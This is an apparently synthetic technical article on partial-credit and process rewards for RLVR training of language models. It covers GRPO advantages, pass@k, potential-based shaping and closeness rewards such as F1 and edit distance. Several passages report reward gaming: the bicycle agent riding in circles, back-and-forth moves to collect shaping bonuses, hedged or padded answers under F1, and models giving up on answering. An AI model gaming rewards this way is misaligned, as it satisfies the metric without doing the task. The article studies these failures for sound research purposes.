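# Partial credit and process rewards for training language models on problems they never fully solve

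## Why training stalls when every sampled answer is wrong

Partial credit and process rewards give a language model some reward during training for a response that does not fully solve the problem, such as an answer close to the right one or a proof whose first half is correct. Researchers turned to them because the usual way of training models on mathematics and programming rewards only complete solutions, so it gives no reward on problems the model never solves.

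The usual method is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). It starts with a base model, already trained on a large body of text, and a set of problems whose answers a program can check. A language model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), drawing one at random according to those probabilities, and repeating, so its responses to the same problem vary. For each problem, the model generates several complete responses, called rollouts. A checker compares each final answer with the correct one, or runs the submitted program against tests, and gives a binary reward of 1 for a fully correct response and 0 for anything else. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters to make the tokens in better rollouts more probable and those in worse rollouts less probable. This cycle repeats for hundreds of steps, each time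 with new responses from the updated model.

At no point does anyone show the model a solution. It can learn only from the solutions it happens to write.

### The GRPO advantage and the all-failed group

To call one rollout better than another, the algorithm needs a baseline. Older methods train a second network to predict the reward. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), drops the second network and compares each rollout with the others on the same problem. If a group of rollouts earns rewards r₁, r₂ and so on, the advantage of rollout i is

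A_i = (r_i − group mean) / (group standard deviation)

For each token in the rollout, the update takes the direction that would make the token more probable and multiplies it by the advantage. A positive advantage raises the token's probability, a negative one lowers it, and a larger magnitude changes it more. Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* that every token of a rollout gets the same advantage, so a solution that sets the problem up correctly but makes a mistake in its last line has the probability of its correct steps lowered too.

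Three groups of four rollouts show how the formula behaves:

| Rewards | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0.25 | 0.433 | −0.58, −0.58, −0.58, 1.73 |
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 | 0.125 | 0.043 | −0.58, −0.58, −0.58, 1.73 |

The top row is an all-failed group. Every reward equals the mean, so every numerator is zero. The denominator is also zero, and implementations add a small constant to it to avoid dividing by zero, as *OR Else* (2026) describes. The advantages are therefore all zero. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) explains that the problem's rewards then contribute nothing to the update, however many rollouts the model generated. The same happens when every rollout succeeds, but in that case the model has little left to learn. Dropping the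 division would not help. RLOO, a related algorithm, only subtracts the average reward of the other rollouts, and it also returns zero for four failures.

When every sampled answer to a problem is wrong, only the reward term is zero. Training on other problems changes the same parameters, so the model can still become able to solve this one, but the failed answers themselves contribute nothing to the update.

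In the bottom row, no rollout solves the problem either, but a partial-credit reward gives one rollout slightly more than the rest. This restores the training signal and produces the same advantages as a group with one full solution. Subtracting the mean removes what the rewards have in common, and dividing by the standard deviation removes their scale, so only their pattern is left. This helps if the extra tenth of a mark reflects real progress, but an arbitrary grading choice or a lucky phrase would be reinforced just as strongly.

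Something similar already happens with binary rewards. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, notes that groups with nearly all answers right or nearly all wrong have a small standard deviation and hence larger advantages. A single success among 16 rollouts gets an advantage of 3.87, while each success gets 1 when half the rollouts succeed. The amplification depends on the algorithm. Under RLOO, the best rollout gets an advantage of 1 in the middle row and 0.1 in the bottom row, so the small difference stays small. Whether a partial-credit scheme is safe therefore depends partly on how the algorithm turns its rewards into advantages.

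### Pass@k and the meaning of zero

How often a model will meet an all-failed group depends on its chance of solving the problem in one attempt. The usual measure for several attempts is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled responses is fully correct. If each response succeeds independently with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Estimating pass@k from only k samples is noisy. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) use the standard remedy. They draw n responses, where n is larger than k, count the c correct ones, and compute the chance that a random choice of k from the n would include at least one correct response.

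If a model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, a group of 16 rollouts will contain a success only 1.6% of the time. The other groups, about 98% of them, contribute nothing to training. The model would need roughly 3,000 samples for a 95% chance of at least one success. During training, this problem is therefore nearly indistinguishable from one the model can never solve.

The same arithmetic limits what anyone can conclude from failures. *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) shows that after n failures and no successes, the 95% upper confidence bound on the success rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). This bound is 31% after 8 failures, about 2.3% after 128, and 0.037% after 8,192. In principle, the success rate is never exactly zero, because the model gives every token, and therefore every finite response, some positive probability. Yue and colleagues add that even random tokens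 would eventually produce a proof, given an astronomical number of samples.

So in practice, "zero base success" has to mean no full solution in a stated, large number of samples from the model before training. Whether a problem qualifies can depend heavily on that number. On a set of dice puzzles that Wu and colleagues tested, the base model solved none with four attempts per puzzle, 54% with 2,048 and all of them with 8,192.

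Checkers also accept some flawed solutions. Most mathematics checkers look only at the final answer, and a model given thousands of attempts will guess some answers correctly. Yue and colleagues checked for this by hand on the 25 problems in GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, that the base model solved in under 5% of its attempts. They found at least one sound chain of reasoning for 24 of them. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), which has harder problems, the figure was 5 of 6, setting aside one ambiguous case. So guessing doesn't explain most of the rare successes, but the samples are small.

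### Correct steps and useful steps

To reward unfinished work, we have to define progress, and a correct step doesn't always bring the solution closer. One of the AIME problems that Yue and colleagues reproduce illustrates this. In a town of 900 residents, 195 own a diamond ring, 367 own a set of golf clubs, 562 own a garden spade, and all 900 own a bag of candy hearts. If 437 residents own exactly two of these four things and 234 own exactly three, how many own all four?

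A response could begin by correctly observing that 705 residents own no diamond ring, which doesn't help solve the problem. It could instead observe, also correctly, that adding up the four totals counts each owner of exactly two things one extra time, each owner of exactly three two extra times, and each owner of all four three extra times. If x residents own all four, then 900 = 2,024 − 437 − 2 × 234 − 3x, and the only step left is to solve for x, which is 73.

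A step can follow correctly from what came before without raising the chance of reaching a full solution. Singh and colleagues credit each step by how much it changes the probability that the model ends with the correct answer. By that measure, the remark about diamond rings earns almost no credit, even though it is correct. If correctness alone were rewarded, the model could keep earning reward by adding more such remarks.

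A response can also reach the right answer through wrong steps. Yue and colleagues print a base model's response to this problem as an example of correct reasoning. It uses the right equation but adds the four totals to get 1,924 instead of 2,024, and adds 437 and 468 to get 805 instead of 905. The two errors cancel, so the final answer of 73 is correct. A binary reward would give the response full credit. A strict check of each line would lower its score, and a measure of usefulness might even reward the second error because it cancels the first.

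### The kinds of partial signal

Researchers have proposed rewards for failed problems that differ in which part of the work they score. Some measure how close the final answer is to the correct one. Others count passed tests or completed subtasks, or measure an improvement such as a shorter running time. Process rewards score the individual steps of a response, either by sampling continuations from each step and counting how many succeed, or by using a step verifier, a model that judges single steps. For proofs and research tasks, which may have no short answer to compare, another language model can grade the whole response using a rubric, a written list of criteria with points for each. All of these are dense rewards, meaning that they distinguish more cases than right and wrong. Most still require a known answer, a test suite or a judge that can recognise good work, which must come from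 outside the model being trained.

### Whether training goes beyond the base model

If binary rewards can only strengthen what the model already samples, training should make the model more reliable without expanding the set of problems it can solve at all. Researchers have debated this since 2025.

Yue and colleagues made the best-known sceptical case. They compared the pass@k curves of base models and their trained versions across mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models solved more problems with one attempt, but the base models caught up and passed them with tens or hundreds of attempts. In one run with GRPO, pass@1 on held-out problems rose from 10.2% to 28.3% while pass@256 fell from 69.1% to 63.9%. On AIME 2024, the base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, and the trained model solved 19 of those 23 and no others. The base model also already gave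 high probability to the trained models' responses. Distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's written solutions, did raise the whole curve. The claim covers only current methods, and they suggest that better exploration or repeated interaction with an environment might change the result.

Liu and colleagues reported the opposite in *ProRL* (2025). They trained a small model with GRPO for much longer than usual, periodically resetting the reference copy that keeps the model from drifting too far. They found that the model learned to solve problems the base model could not, especially in domains where the base model was weak.

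Wu and colleagues then tested the ProRL models question by question, allowing between 1,024 and 16,384 attempts on each. In most of the puzzle families they plot, the base model eventually solved everything the trained model could. In three families, the trained model stayed ahead up to the largest number of attempts shown, so training did expand the range of problems the model could solve in some cases. But across 3,404 questions, the second version of ProRL solved 48 that the base model never did and failed on 175 that the base model had solved. Chance affects which questions count as gains or losses, but chance alone would produce about as many of one as the other.

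That comparison sets a high bar for calling an ability new. On a set of hard graph-colouring puzzles, one-attempt accuracy rose from 12% to 96%, but Wu and colleagues count this as preservation because the base model also solved every puzzle when given 2,048 attempts. Anyone limited to one attempt would call it a new ability, so part of the disagreement is over what "new" means.

The 2026 replies mostly try to explain how both results can hold. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, start from the pass@k formula. If a problem yields even one success in eight rollouts, its pass@256 is probably already close to 1. Further training on it can barely raise that figure, but it can narrow the range of responses the model produces and so lower pass@256 on other problems. Overall pass@256 may therefore fall even when the model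 has learned to solve some new problems. When they followed individual problems through training, some with no success in 256 attempts became solvable, while a larger number went from solvable to unsolved. The evidence for new abilities is weaker than it looks, since a model that fails 256 times could still have a success rate as high as 1.2%, and it may have missed some of these problems by chance the first time.

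Their other experiment, which bears more directly on failed problems, restricted updates to problems with no success in eight rollouts. Pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. Under GRPO, the advantages would have been zero, and so would the updates. Chen and colleagues score a wrong answer −1, which lowers the probability of each failed response as long as the group mean isn't subtracted from the score. A model can thus learn from failures without partial credit, but only what to avoid. Eight failed attempts also fall far short of showing that the base model's success rate on a problem is zero.

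Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, attribute the difference to how familiar the material is. They trained an image classifier mostly on a few common classes of handwritten digit and then continued with GRPO. Training on the rare classes widened the range of images it could classify, until it began to forget the common ones. They argue that the same happens in language models, with gains visible in unfamiliar domains, where there is little to forget, but hidden by forgetting in mathematics and programming. A digit classifier has only a few possible answers, all easy to sample, so the experiment is better evidence about forgetting than about finding new solutions.

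Other results from 2026 are mixed. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports the sceptics' pattern in a 14-billion-parameter model, with pass@1 rising by 2.1 points and pass@64 falling from 66.7% to 63.3%. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied reinforcement learning to unfinished base models and saw pass@1 and pass@32 rise together on grade-school mathematics, although a gain at 32 attempts is weak evidence that a model can solve new problems. Cai and colleagues found that ordinary training lowered pass@256 by 0.5 points on average. Their own method, which adds a few teacher-written solutions for problems at or beyond the edge of the student's ability, raised it by 9.8 points. This clearly expanded the range of problems the student could solve, but part of the expansion came from the teacher, which is consistent with what Yue and colleagues had found about distillation.

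Nearly all of this evidence concerns binary rewards and tells us less about dense ones. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) compared sparse and dense rewards directly, on a target output that a small model produced about 0.5% of the time. Training with the sparse reward failed, while training with a dense one raised the rate to nearly 50%. This is strong evidence that a dense reward can help when successes are rare. It doesn't settle whether one helps when every sampled answer is wrong, because at a 0.5% success rate, a sample of 128 responses would contain at least one success almost half the time.

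## What a partial reward can and cannot add to the training goal

Rewarding progress works only if the behaviour that earns the most reward also solves the problem. The standard example of a reward that failed this condition is from *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998), in which Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to balance on a simulated bicycle and then ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. It learned to ride in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, earning reward on the part of each circle that brought it closer to the goal.

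Klassen's lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), give the example of an agent on a short road. The agent loses 1 point for every move, earns 100 for reaching the goal, and gets a bonus of 3 for each move towards it. One move forward and one move back together earn 2 − 1 = 1 point, so an agent with unlimited time earns more by going back and forth than by finishing. Subtracting 3 points for each move back fixes this. The pair of moves then loses 2 points, as it would without the bonus, and the agent has to reach the goal to come out ahead.

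### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this correction into a general rule. They give every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and add to the original reward for moving from s to s′ the term

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. For a language model, the state is the prompt plus everything the model has written so far, and an action is the next token or reasoning step. The policy is the model's set of probabilities for its next action. The potential can be any function of the state, such as an estimate of how much of the solution is complete.

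Ng and colleagues proved that a policy is best with this extra reward exactly when it is best without it. They also showed that an added reward of any other form may produce a worse policy, unless one assumes more about the task. Such a reward may still work on a given task, but it has no general guarantee.

For a response of finite length with γ = 1, the proof takes one line. Call the prompt s₀ and the states after each of N steps s₁ to s_N. The shaping rewards add up to

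[Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + [Φ(s_N) − Φ(s_{N−1})] = Φ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

The intermediate potentials cancel because each is added once and subtracted once. If the final potential is zero, the total is −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the prompt. This adds the same offset to every response to that prompt, so their order doesn't change. The expected reward of every policy also shifts by the same constant, so the whole ranking of policies stays the same.

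The potential must be zero at the end of an attempt. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) shows why with a choice between two final states. The first has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, while the second has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. If the starting potential is 0 and γ = 1, shaping brings the total reward to 1,000 for the first state and 110 for the second, so the agent prefers the worse one. Leaving out the last shaping reward doesn't solve the problem, because the shaping rewards then add up to Φ(s_{N−1}) − Φ(s₀), and the agent can still gain by reaching a high potential just before it stops. Grześ instead sets the potential to zero wherever an attempt ends, including when time runs out. For a language model, that includes responses that hit the length limit.

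The shaping term must also use the same discount as the rest of the reward, as *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) notes. Sources differ on whether the potential may change during training. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) cites an earlier proof that the guarantee survives such changes, while *Length Value Model* (2026) says it no longer applies directly when the potential and the policy change together. For finite responses, the effect depends on when the potential changes. If one frozen copy of the potential scores every step of every rollout in a group, the sums cancel, and updating the potential before the next group does no harm. If the potential changes halfway through a response, the same state can be added to the sum with one value and subtracted with another, which leaves the difference in the reward.

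### Why safe shaping leaves failed answers tied

The cancellation that keeps the training goal unchanged also removes the signal from a group in which every rollout fails. Each rollout receives its original reward of 0 plus the same −Φ(s₀). GRPO subtracts the group mean, so every advantage is still zero.

Scoring the steps separately might seem to avoid this. Let Q(s, a) be the expected reward still to come if the model takes action a in state s and then continues with its current policy. Let V(s) be the average of Q over the actions the model might take there. The advantage of the action is A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s). From state s onwards, the remaining shaping rewards always add up to −Φ(s), whatever the model writes next, by the same cancellation as before. With shaping, therefore,

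Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s)

V′(s) = V(s) − Φ(s)

A′(s, a) = A(s, a)

These identities hold for any policy, as Klassen points out, so they apply to a half-trained model as well as a perfect one. If the model has no chance of solving the problem, Q and V are zero everywhere and so is every advantage, even if the potential's designer knew the complete solution. If the chance is tiny but positive, the expected update is exactly as small as with the binary reward.

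Two failed responses of four steps each illustrate this numerically. Response A progresses steadily towards the solution until a mistake in its last step. Response B makes a little progress early on, then loses it and makes no more. The potential estimates how much of the solution is complete. In both responses, it starts at 0.1 for the prompt and goes to zero at the end.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Total |
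|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: potential before the step | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.8 | |
| A: potential after the step | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0 | |
| A: shaping reward | +0.2 | +0.3 | +0.2 | −0.8 | −0.1 |
| A: shaping reward from this step on | −0.1 | −0.3 | −0.6 | −0.8 | |
| B: potential before the step | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | |
| B: potential after the step | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | |
| B: shaping reward | +0.1 | −0.1 | 0 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
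| B: shaping reward from this step on | −0.1 | −0.2 | −0.1 | −0.1 | |

Both responses total −0.1, although most teachers would give A more marks. A's earlier steps earn more reward than B's, but A loses all of it in the last step. If that step had been correct, A's total would have been 0.9, which is 1 more than B's, the same gap as under the binary reward.

At every step, the total reward from that step on is minus the potential of the state before it. That number was already fixed when the model chose the step, so it can't favour one choice over another. Subtracting V′(s), which equals −Φ(s) when success is impossible, leaves an advantage of zero at all eight steps. An algorithm that skips this subtraction will still update the model after a single sample, but the update is noise. The same number multiplies the update for every step the model could have taken from that state, and because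 the probabilities of those steps must add up to 1, the updates cancel on average. In proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older method that uses a second network to predict reward, even this noise can disappear. *PROMPTMINER* (2025) proves in an appendix that PPO's estimated advantages for each sample are the same with or without the partial reward once that network's predictions have shifted by the potential.

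Shaping nevertheless has a reputation for speeding up learning. Ng and colleagues tested it on agents that had to cross a grid from one corner to the opposite one. The agents lost 1 point per move, and each move went in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and otherwise in a random one. The potential used for shaping was the negative of the distance to the goal divided by 0.8, a rough estimate of the best achievable score from each square. Classical agents estimate the value of each action, often starting at zero, and mostly choose the action with the highest estimate. Shaping has the same effect as giving them better initial estimates, so it changes what they try before they have ever reached the goal. If the potential equals the best achievable score exactly, the shaped value of every state under the best policy is zero, so an initial estimate of zero is already right.

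GRPO keeps no such estimates. A potential could change what the model tries only by changing the updates, and shaping leaves those the same on average. So the help that shaping gives in a grid world doesn't carry over to a language model whose attempts all fail.

### How a partial reward does create a signal

A reward can distinguish between failed responses only if their credit doesn't fully cancel. The simplest way to ensure this is to let each response keep its credit at the end. If response A keeps its final potential of 0.8 and response B keeps its final potential of 0.1, their totals become 0.7 and 0, and GRPO gives them advantages of 1 and −1 in a group of two. Rewards for close answers, passed tests and rubric marks all give failed responses credit for where they ended up.

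If failed responses keep their partial credit, the training goal is no longer guaranteed to stay the same. As long as a full solution scores more than anything else, a model able to solve the problem every time would still do best by solving it. For a model that can't, the ranking of policies may change, and a safe partial answer can score higher on average than a risky full attempt. How far the goal moves also depends on whether credit can accumulate. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) distinguishes a bonus given once for reaching a milestone, which can still change which attempts the reward favours, from a bonus repeated at every step, which can favour longer attempts or delay finishing. Suppose each correct step earns 0.1 and a full solution earns 1 more. A four-step solution then earns 1.4, while a failed response with 15 correct steps that make no progress earns 1.5.

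A claim that a reward preserves the best policy therefore needs checking at the end of the response. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning*, trained a model to score the quality of reasoning and used the score as an extra reward. A wrong response receives 0, and a correct one receives 0.8 plus 0.2 times its quality score, which lies between 0 and 1. They use potential-based shaping to argue that this reward leaves the set of best policies unchanged, but their proof sets the potential to zero at the prompt and not at the end of the response, so the final quality score stays in the reward.

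The reward can change the ranking of policies. A policy that is right 90% of the time with a quality score of 0.1 earns 0.738 on average, while one that is right 80% of the time with a score of 0.9 earns 0.784, so the reward favours the less accurate policy. This didn't cause trouble in the reported experiments, where the average scores of three models rose by 2 to 4 points compared with training on correctness alone. Those gains are little evidence that the reward helps with unsolved problems, because every wrong response earns 0 and a group in which every response fails remains tied.

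Another way to avoid the cancellation is to credit each step only with its own shaping reward and ignore later ones. The four steps of response A would then have advantages of +0.2, +0.3, +0.2 and −0.8. The −0.8 would count only against step 4, so it would no longer cancel the gains of the earlier steps. Training would make the three good steps more likely and the mistake less likely, as one would want from a process reward.

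Immediate credit ignores a step's later consequences. Suppose step 3 had chosen a method that looked promising but could never solve the problem, and the potential, which estimates progress, fell only when the method failed in step 4. Step 3 would still earn +0.2, and training would teach the model to choose that method again. A perfect potential would have fallen at step 3, so how well immediate credit works depends on how accurate the potential is.

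Immediate credit is exact when the potential is V(s), the model's own probability of reaching a correct answer from state s. In written reasoning, the next state s′ is the old text plus the new step, so Q(s, a) = V(s′), and the change V(s′) − V(s) is the true advantage of the step. Singh and colleagues use an estimate of this change as step credit. This credit keeps the original goal, but where the model has no chance of success, all the values are zero, so their differences are too.

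The same difficulty affects methods that build the potential from the agent's own experience. *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (2025) uses the agent's current estimate of each state's value as the potential, so the designer doesn't have to invent one. Before the first success, though, an accurate estimate contains no information about which failures came closer. *TACO* (2026), a method for training agents to use tools, sets the potential to the outcome reward that a probe of the unfinished attempt would earn. If that reward is binary and no probe finds the right answer, the potential also stays at zero. The paper presents the shaping theorem as an argument for the method's soundness, not as a guarantee for the full procedure, because the method applies the signal to groups and whole attempts under GRPO's normalization.

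When the model's own values are all zero, information about which steps help has to come from elsewhere. A stronger model may solve the problem from some intermediate states and not from others, so the change in its chance of success can rank steps that the weaker model's results can't distinguish. However, a step that helps the stronger model may be useless to a model that can't carry out the rest. A learned model can instead predict a step's value from examples of other problems, but training then inherits its errors. Values from either source cancel if they are used as a proper potential, which is zero at the end of the response, and each step's credit includes all the rewards that follow. They create a training signal only if the response keeps the credit at the end or each step is credited only with its immediate reward.

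For formal proofs, a proof assistant such as Lean is a more dependable outside source because it checks each step mechanically. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) describes an ideal potential that rises until the first error in the proof, where it collapses. Credit based on changes in this potential would be positive before the error, negative at the error and zero afterwards. Since the true values are unknown, the paper uses the potential only as a model of what good step credit should look like and claims no formal guarantee. Lean can verify that a step is valid, but the step's usefulness still has to be estimated.

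## Rewarding answers that come close to the correct one

Most training problems come with a correct answer, which is the easiest source of information about failed responses to use. The reward can depend on how far a response's answer is from the correct one, so that closer wrong answers earn more.

### Measures of closeness

The measure depends on the type of answer. In the table, e is the absolute difference between the predicted number and the correct one.

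| Reward | Formula | Example | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token F1 | 2 × shared tokens / (predicted tokens + reference tokens) | 5 tokens predicted, 3 in the reference, 2 shared | 0.5 |
| Absolute error | −e | 110 for a correct value of 100 | −10 |
| Relative error | max(0, 1 − e / size of the correct value) | 110 for 100 | 0.9 |
| Threshold | 1 if e ≤ δ, otherwise 0 | 110 for 100, with δ = 5 | 0 |
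| Edit distance | max(0, 1 − D/n) | "colour" for "color" | 0.83 |
| Set overlap | elements in both sets / elements in either set | {2, 3, 5} for {2, 3, 7} | 0.5 |
| Interval overlap | length in both intervals / length in either interval | 10–20 for 15–25 | 0.33 |
| Text similarity | 2M/T | `if i >= n:` for `if i <= n:` | 0.9 |

Token F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Precision is the share of predicted tokens that also appear in the reference, here 2/5 = 0.4. Recall is the share of reference tokens that also appear in the prediction, here 2/3 = 0.67. F1 is then 2 × 0.4 × 0.67 / (0.4 + 0.67) = 0.5, which the formula in the table gives directly. For edit distance, D is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one string into the other, and n is the length of the longer string. For text similarity, M is the number of characters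 that match in order, and T is the total number of characters in the two texts.

Under GRPO, the choice between absolute and relative error often makes no difference. All rollouts in a group share the same correct value, so the two rewards differ only by a shift and a scale, and GRPO removes both. Flooring the reward at zero matters more. Suppose the correct value is 100 and four rollouts answer 101, 110, 130 and 5,000. With absolute error and no floor, the last answer dominates the standard deviation. The advantages are 0.58, 0.58, 0.57 and −1.73, so training hardly distinguishes 101 from 130. With relative error and a reward floored at zero, the advantages are 0.88, 0.65, 0.14 and −1.67.

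Rewards based on thresholds or interval overlap can still leave a group tied, because every answer gets zero if all the numbers fall outside the threshold or all the intervals miss the reference.

### When a near miss reflects nearly right work

How close an answer comes to the correct one reflects the quality of the work when small mistakes in the work cause small errors in the answer. This is usually true of forecasts and measured quantities. If a sales forecast uses a growth rate that is slightly too high, the result is slightly too high. Ranking failed forecasts by their error therefore roughly ranks the work behind them. A lucky guess can still be close, but over many problems good methods will come closer than bad ones.

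Exact integer answers often lack this property. One problem from the 2025 AIME is to count the pairs of integers x and y between −100 and 100 that satisfy 12x² − xy − 6y² = 0. The left side factors into (3x + 2y)(4x − 3y). The first factor is zero for 67 pairs and the second for 51, and both include (0, 0), so the answer is 67 + 51 − 1 = 117. A response that answers 118 has probably counted (0, 0) twice and done everything else correctly. A response that finds only the first factor's pairs answers 67, after doing about half the work. If the score is one minus the relative error, a blind guess of 120 gets 0.97 and the half-finished solution gets 0.57.

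In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues used this problem and gave the answer 118 a reward of 0.6 because they knew which mistake leads to it. The answer 116 is just as close to the correct one but earned no such credit. A formula based only on distance would reward both answers equally because it doesn't include this knowledge of the problem.

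### Edit distance on a target string

Clay and colleagues also tested a task in which closeness and progress are nearly the same thing. The model had to produce a 68-character film quotation that begins "life is like a box of chocolates". They compared a reward based on edit distance with a binary reward that included a small deduction for extra text.

The edit-distance reward raised the success rate of Qwen3-1.7B, a model with 1.7 billion parameters, from 0.48% to 48.8%, while the binary reward raised it only to 10.0%. The benefit depended on the starting rate. Qwen2-7B started at 3.5% and reached over 98% with either reward. Qwen2-1.5B started at 0.31% and reached only 0.7% with the binary reward and 7% with edit distance.

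Edit distance did worse than the binary reward on a model already fine-tuned on the quotation. This model, Qwen3-1.7B, initially produced the string 14% of the time. The binary reward raised the rate to 98.7%, while edit distance left it lower. Clay and colleagues suggest that edit distance gives too little incentive to get the string exactly right. For example, the target spells "you're" without an apostrophe. An otherwise perfect response with the apostrophe earns 1 − 1/69 = 0.986. Removing the apostrophe adds only 0.014, compared with a full point under the binary reward. GRPO can amplify such a small gap, but only in a group where the other rewards are equally close together.

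Neither reward helped models that never produced the string. Qwen3-8B failed in all 10,000 initial samples, which puts its success rate below about 0.03% with 95% confidence, and it was still at zero after training. The same happened to copies of all four models that Clay and colleagues had first trained to avoid the quotation. They attribute this to the lack of any initial success. That explains why the binary reward failed but not why edit distance did, since edit distance also ranks wrong strings.

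The formula may be partly responsible. Turning a 680-character response into the target takes at least 612 deletions, so the response earns at most 0.1 regardless of its content. The reward therefore depends mostly on length among long responses, and among short ones it initially depends on which letters happen to match the target. Neither pattern leads the model quickly to the target sentence. For this task, there is no evidence that an edit-distance reward teaches a model something new when its starting success rate is below about 0.3%.

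### Word overlap and padded answers

The most direct comparisons between token F1 and exact match come from agents that answer questions by searching the web or an encyclopedia, and the results conflict. *R1-Searcher* (2025) got its best results with F1 and its worst with exact match, while a looser check that accepts any answer containing the reference fell in between. *ZeroSearch* (2025) also chose F1, after finding that its exact-match reward led the model to write overlong answers that were more likely to include the right one. A strict match would give such answers no credit, so the reward it called exact match seems to have accepted any answer containing the reference.

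Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?*, found the opposite. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to search Wikipedia and tested it on seven sets of questions. Training with exact match gave an average exact-match score of 0.422, and training with F1 gave 0.391. The F1-trained model also scored lower on F1, at 0.471 against 0.496. As its training went on, it increasingly gave no answer, while its accuracy on the questions it did answer stayed fairly stable.

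Xu and colleagues explain that no answer and a wrong answer both earn zero, so nothing discourages the model from giving up. But that is also true of exact match, so it doesn't explain why F1 was less stable. They solved the problem by subtracting 0.1 when the model skipped the search and another 0.1 when it gave no answer, which also raised the exact-match score to 0.429. They didn't report results for training on exact match with the same penalties, so the small lead over its score of 0.422 may come from the penalties rather than partial credit. The penalties may also help explain the conflict with *R1-Searcher*, which strictly enforced its answer format during training and so may have prevented skipped answers from the start.

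F1 can also reward hedging. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.5 each to Paris and Lyon as the answer to a question. Naming one of them scores 1 or 0, for an average of 0.5. Writing "Paris Lyon" shares one token with the reference either way, so it always scores 2 × 1 / (2 + 1) = 0.67. Under exact match, it would score 0. Xu and colleagues did find somewhat longer answers with F1, averaging 2.85 tokens in the first 250 training steps, compared with 2.42 with exact match.

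Rewarding a model for word overlap with the reference answer doesn't always make it more accurate. In *P2S*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with GRPO, using an F1 score over single words as the reward. On open-ended medical questions, overlap rose from 40.3 to 46.2, but accuracy, averaged over three language-model judges, went from 21.8% to 21.4%. On DROP, a reading test whose questions require arithmetic or sorting over a passage, the same reward raised overlap from 42.2 to 70.9 and accuracy from 50.5% to 61.5%. The answer to a reading question is often a number or a name in the passage, so sharing its words is close to being right, whereas a medical answer can share most of its words with the reference and still name the wrong drug.

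### Similarity between code patches

Rewarding closeness is useful in software repair because running a real project's tests is often impractical or impossible, while public repositories contain millions of past fixes. In *SWE-RL*, Wei, Duchenne and colleagues (2025) gave a 70-billion-parameter Llama model a bug report and the full contents of the relevant files, and had it write a patch (a set of code changes). A patch in the wrong format earned −1. Any other patch earned a score between 0 and 1 for how similar its text was to the patch that the project's developers had accepted.

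They also trained a version that earned a reward of 1 only for exactly matching the developers' patch. Its average reward was still about zero at the end of training, because programmers rarely write the same fix character for character. This is close to the case where every rollout fails. Given the right files and one attempt per issue, the model trained with the similarity reward repaired 34.8% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs. The exact-match version repaired fewer, although it learned the required format about as well.

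The untrained model repaired 5.4%, but this exaggerates the gain in skill because only 12.2% of its responses were in a valid format. When Wei and colleagues discarded invalid responses and took a majority vote over 20 samples, it repaired 16.6%. The improvement is still real, since the benchmark checks whether a patch works and not whether it resembles the developers' patch. But an exact match is a much stricter standard than a working fix, so the experiment doesn't show that a similarity reward works better than a binary reward based on running the tests.

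Text similarity can also rank patches in the wrong order. If the correct line is `if i <= n:`, then `if i >= n:` reverses the comparison but scores 0.90. The line `if not i > n:` is equivalent to the correct one for ordinary numbers but scores only 0.70. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that their reward may discourage the model from exploring fixes that work equally well but look different.

Later work on code repair found further limits to rewarding text similarity. In *Satori-SWE* (2025), a reward for matching the reference text reduced syntax errors but didn't improve the model's reasoning, while a trained reward model improved repairs but led to more syntax errors. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports that text similarity was an unreliable guide when it was below 0.5. Scores from a language model that compared the meaning of the generated and reference patches remained useful even when the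 code looked quite different. Text similarity is therefore least reliable for attempts far from the reference, and a model produces only such attempts on problems well beyond its ability.

### The probability of the correct answer

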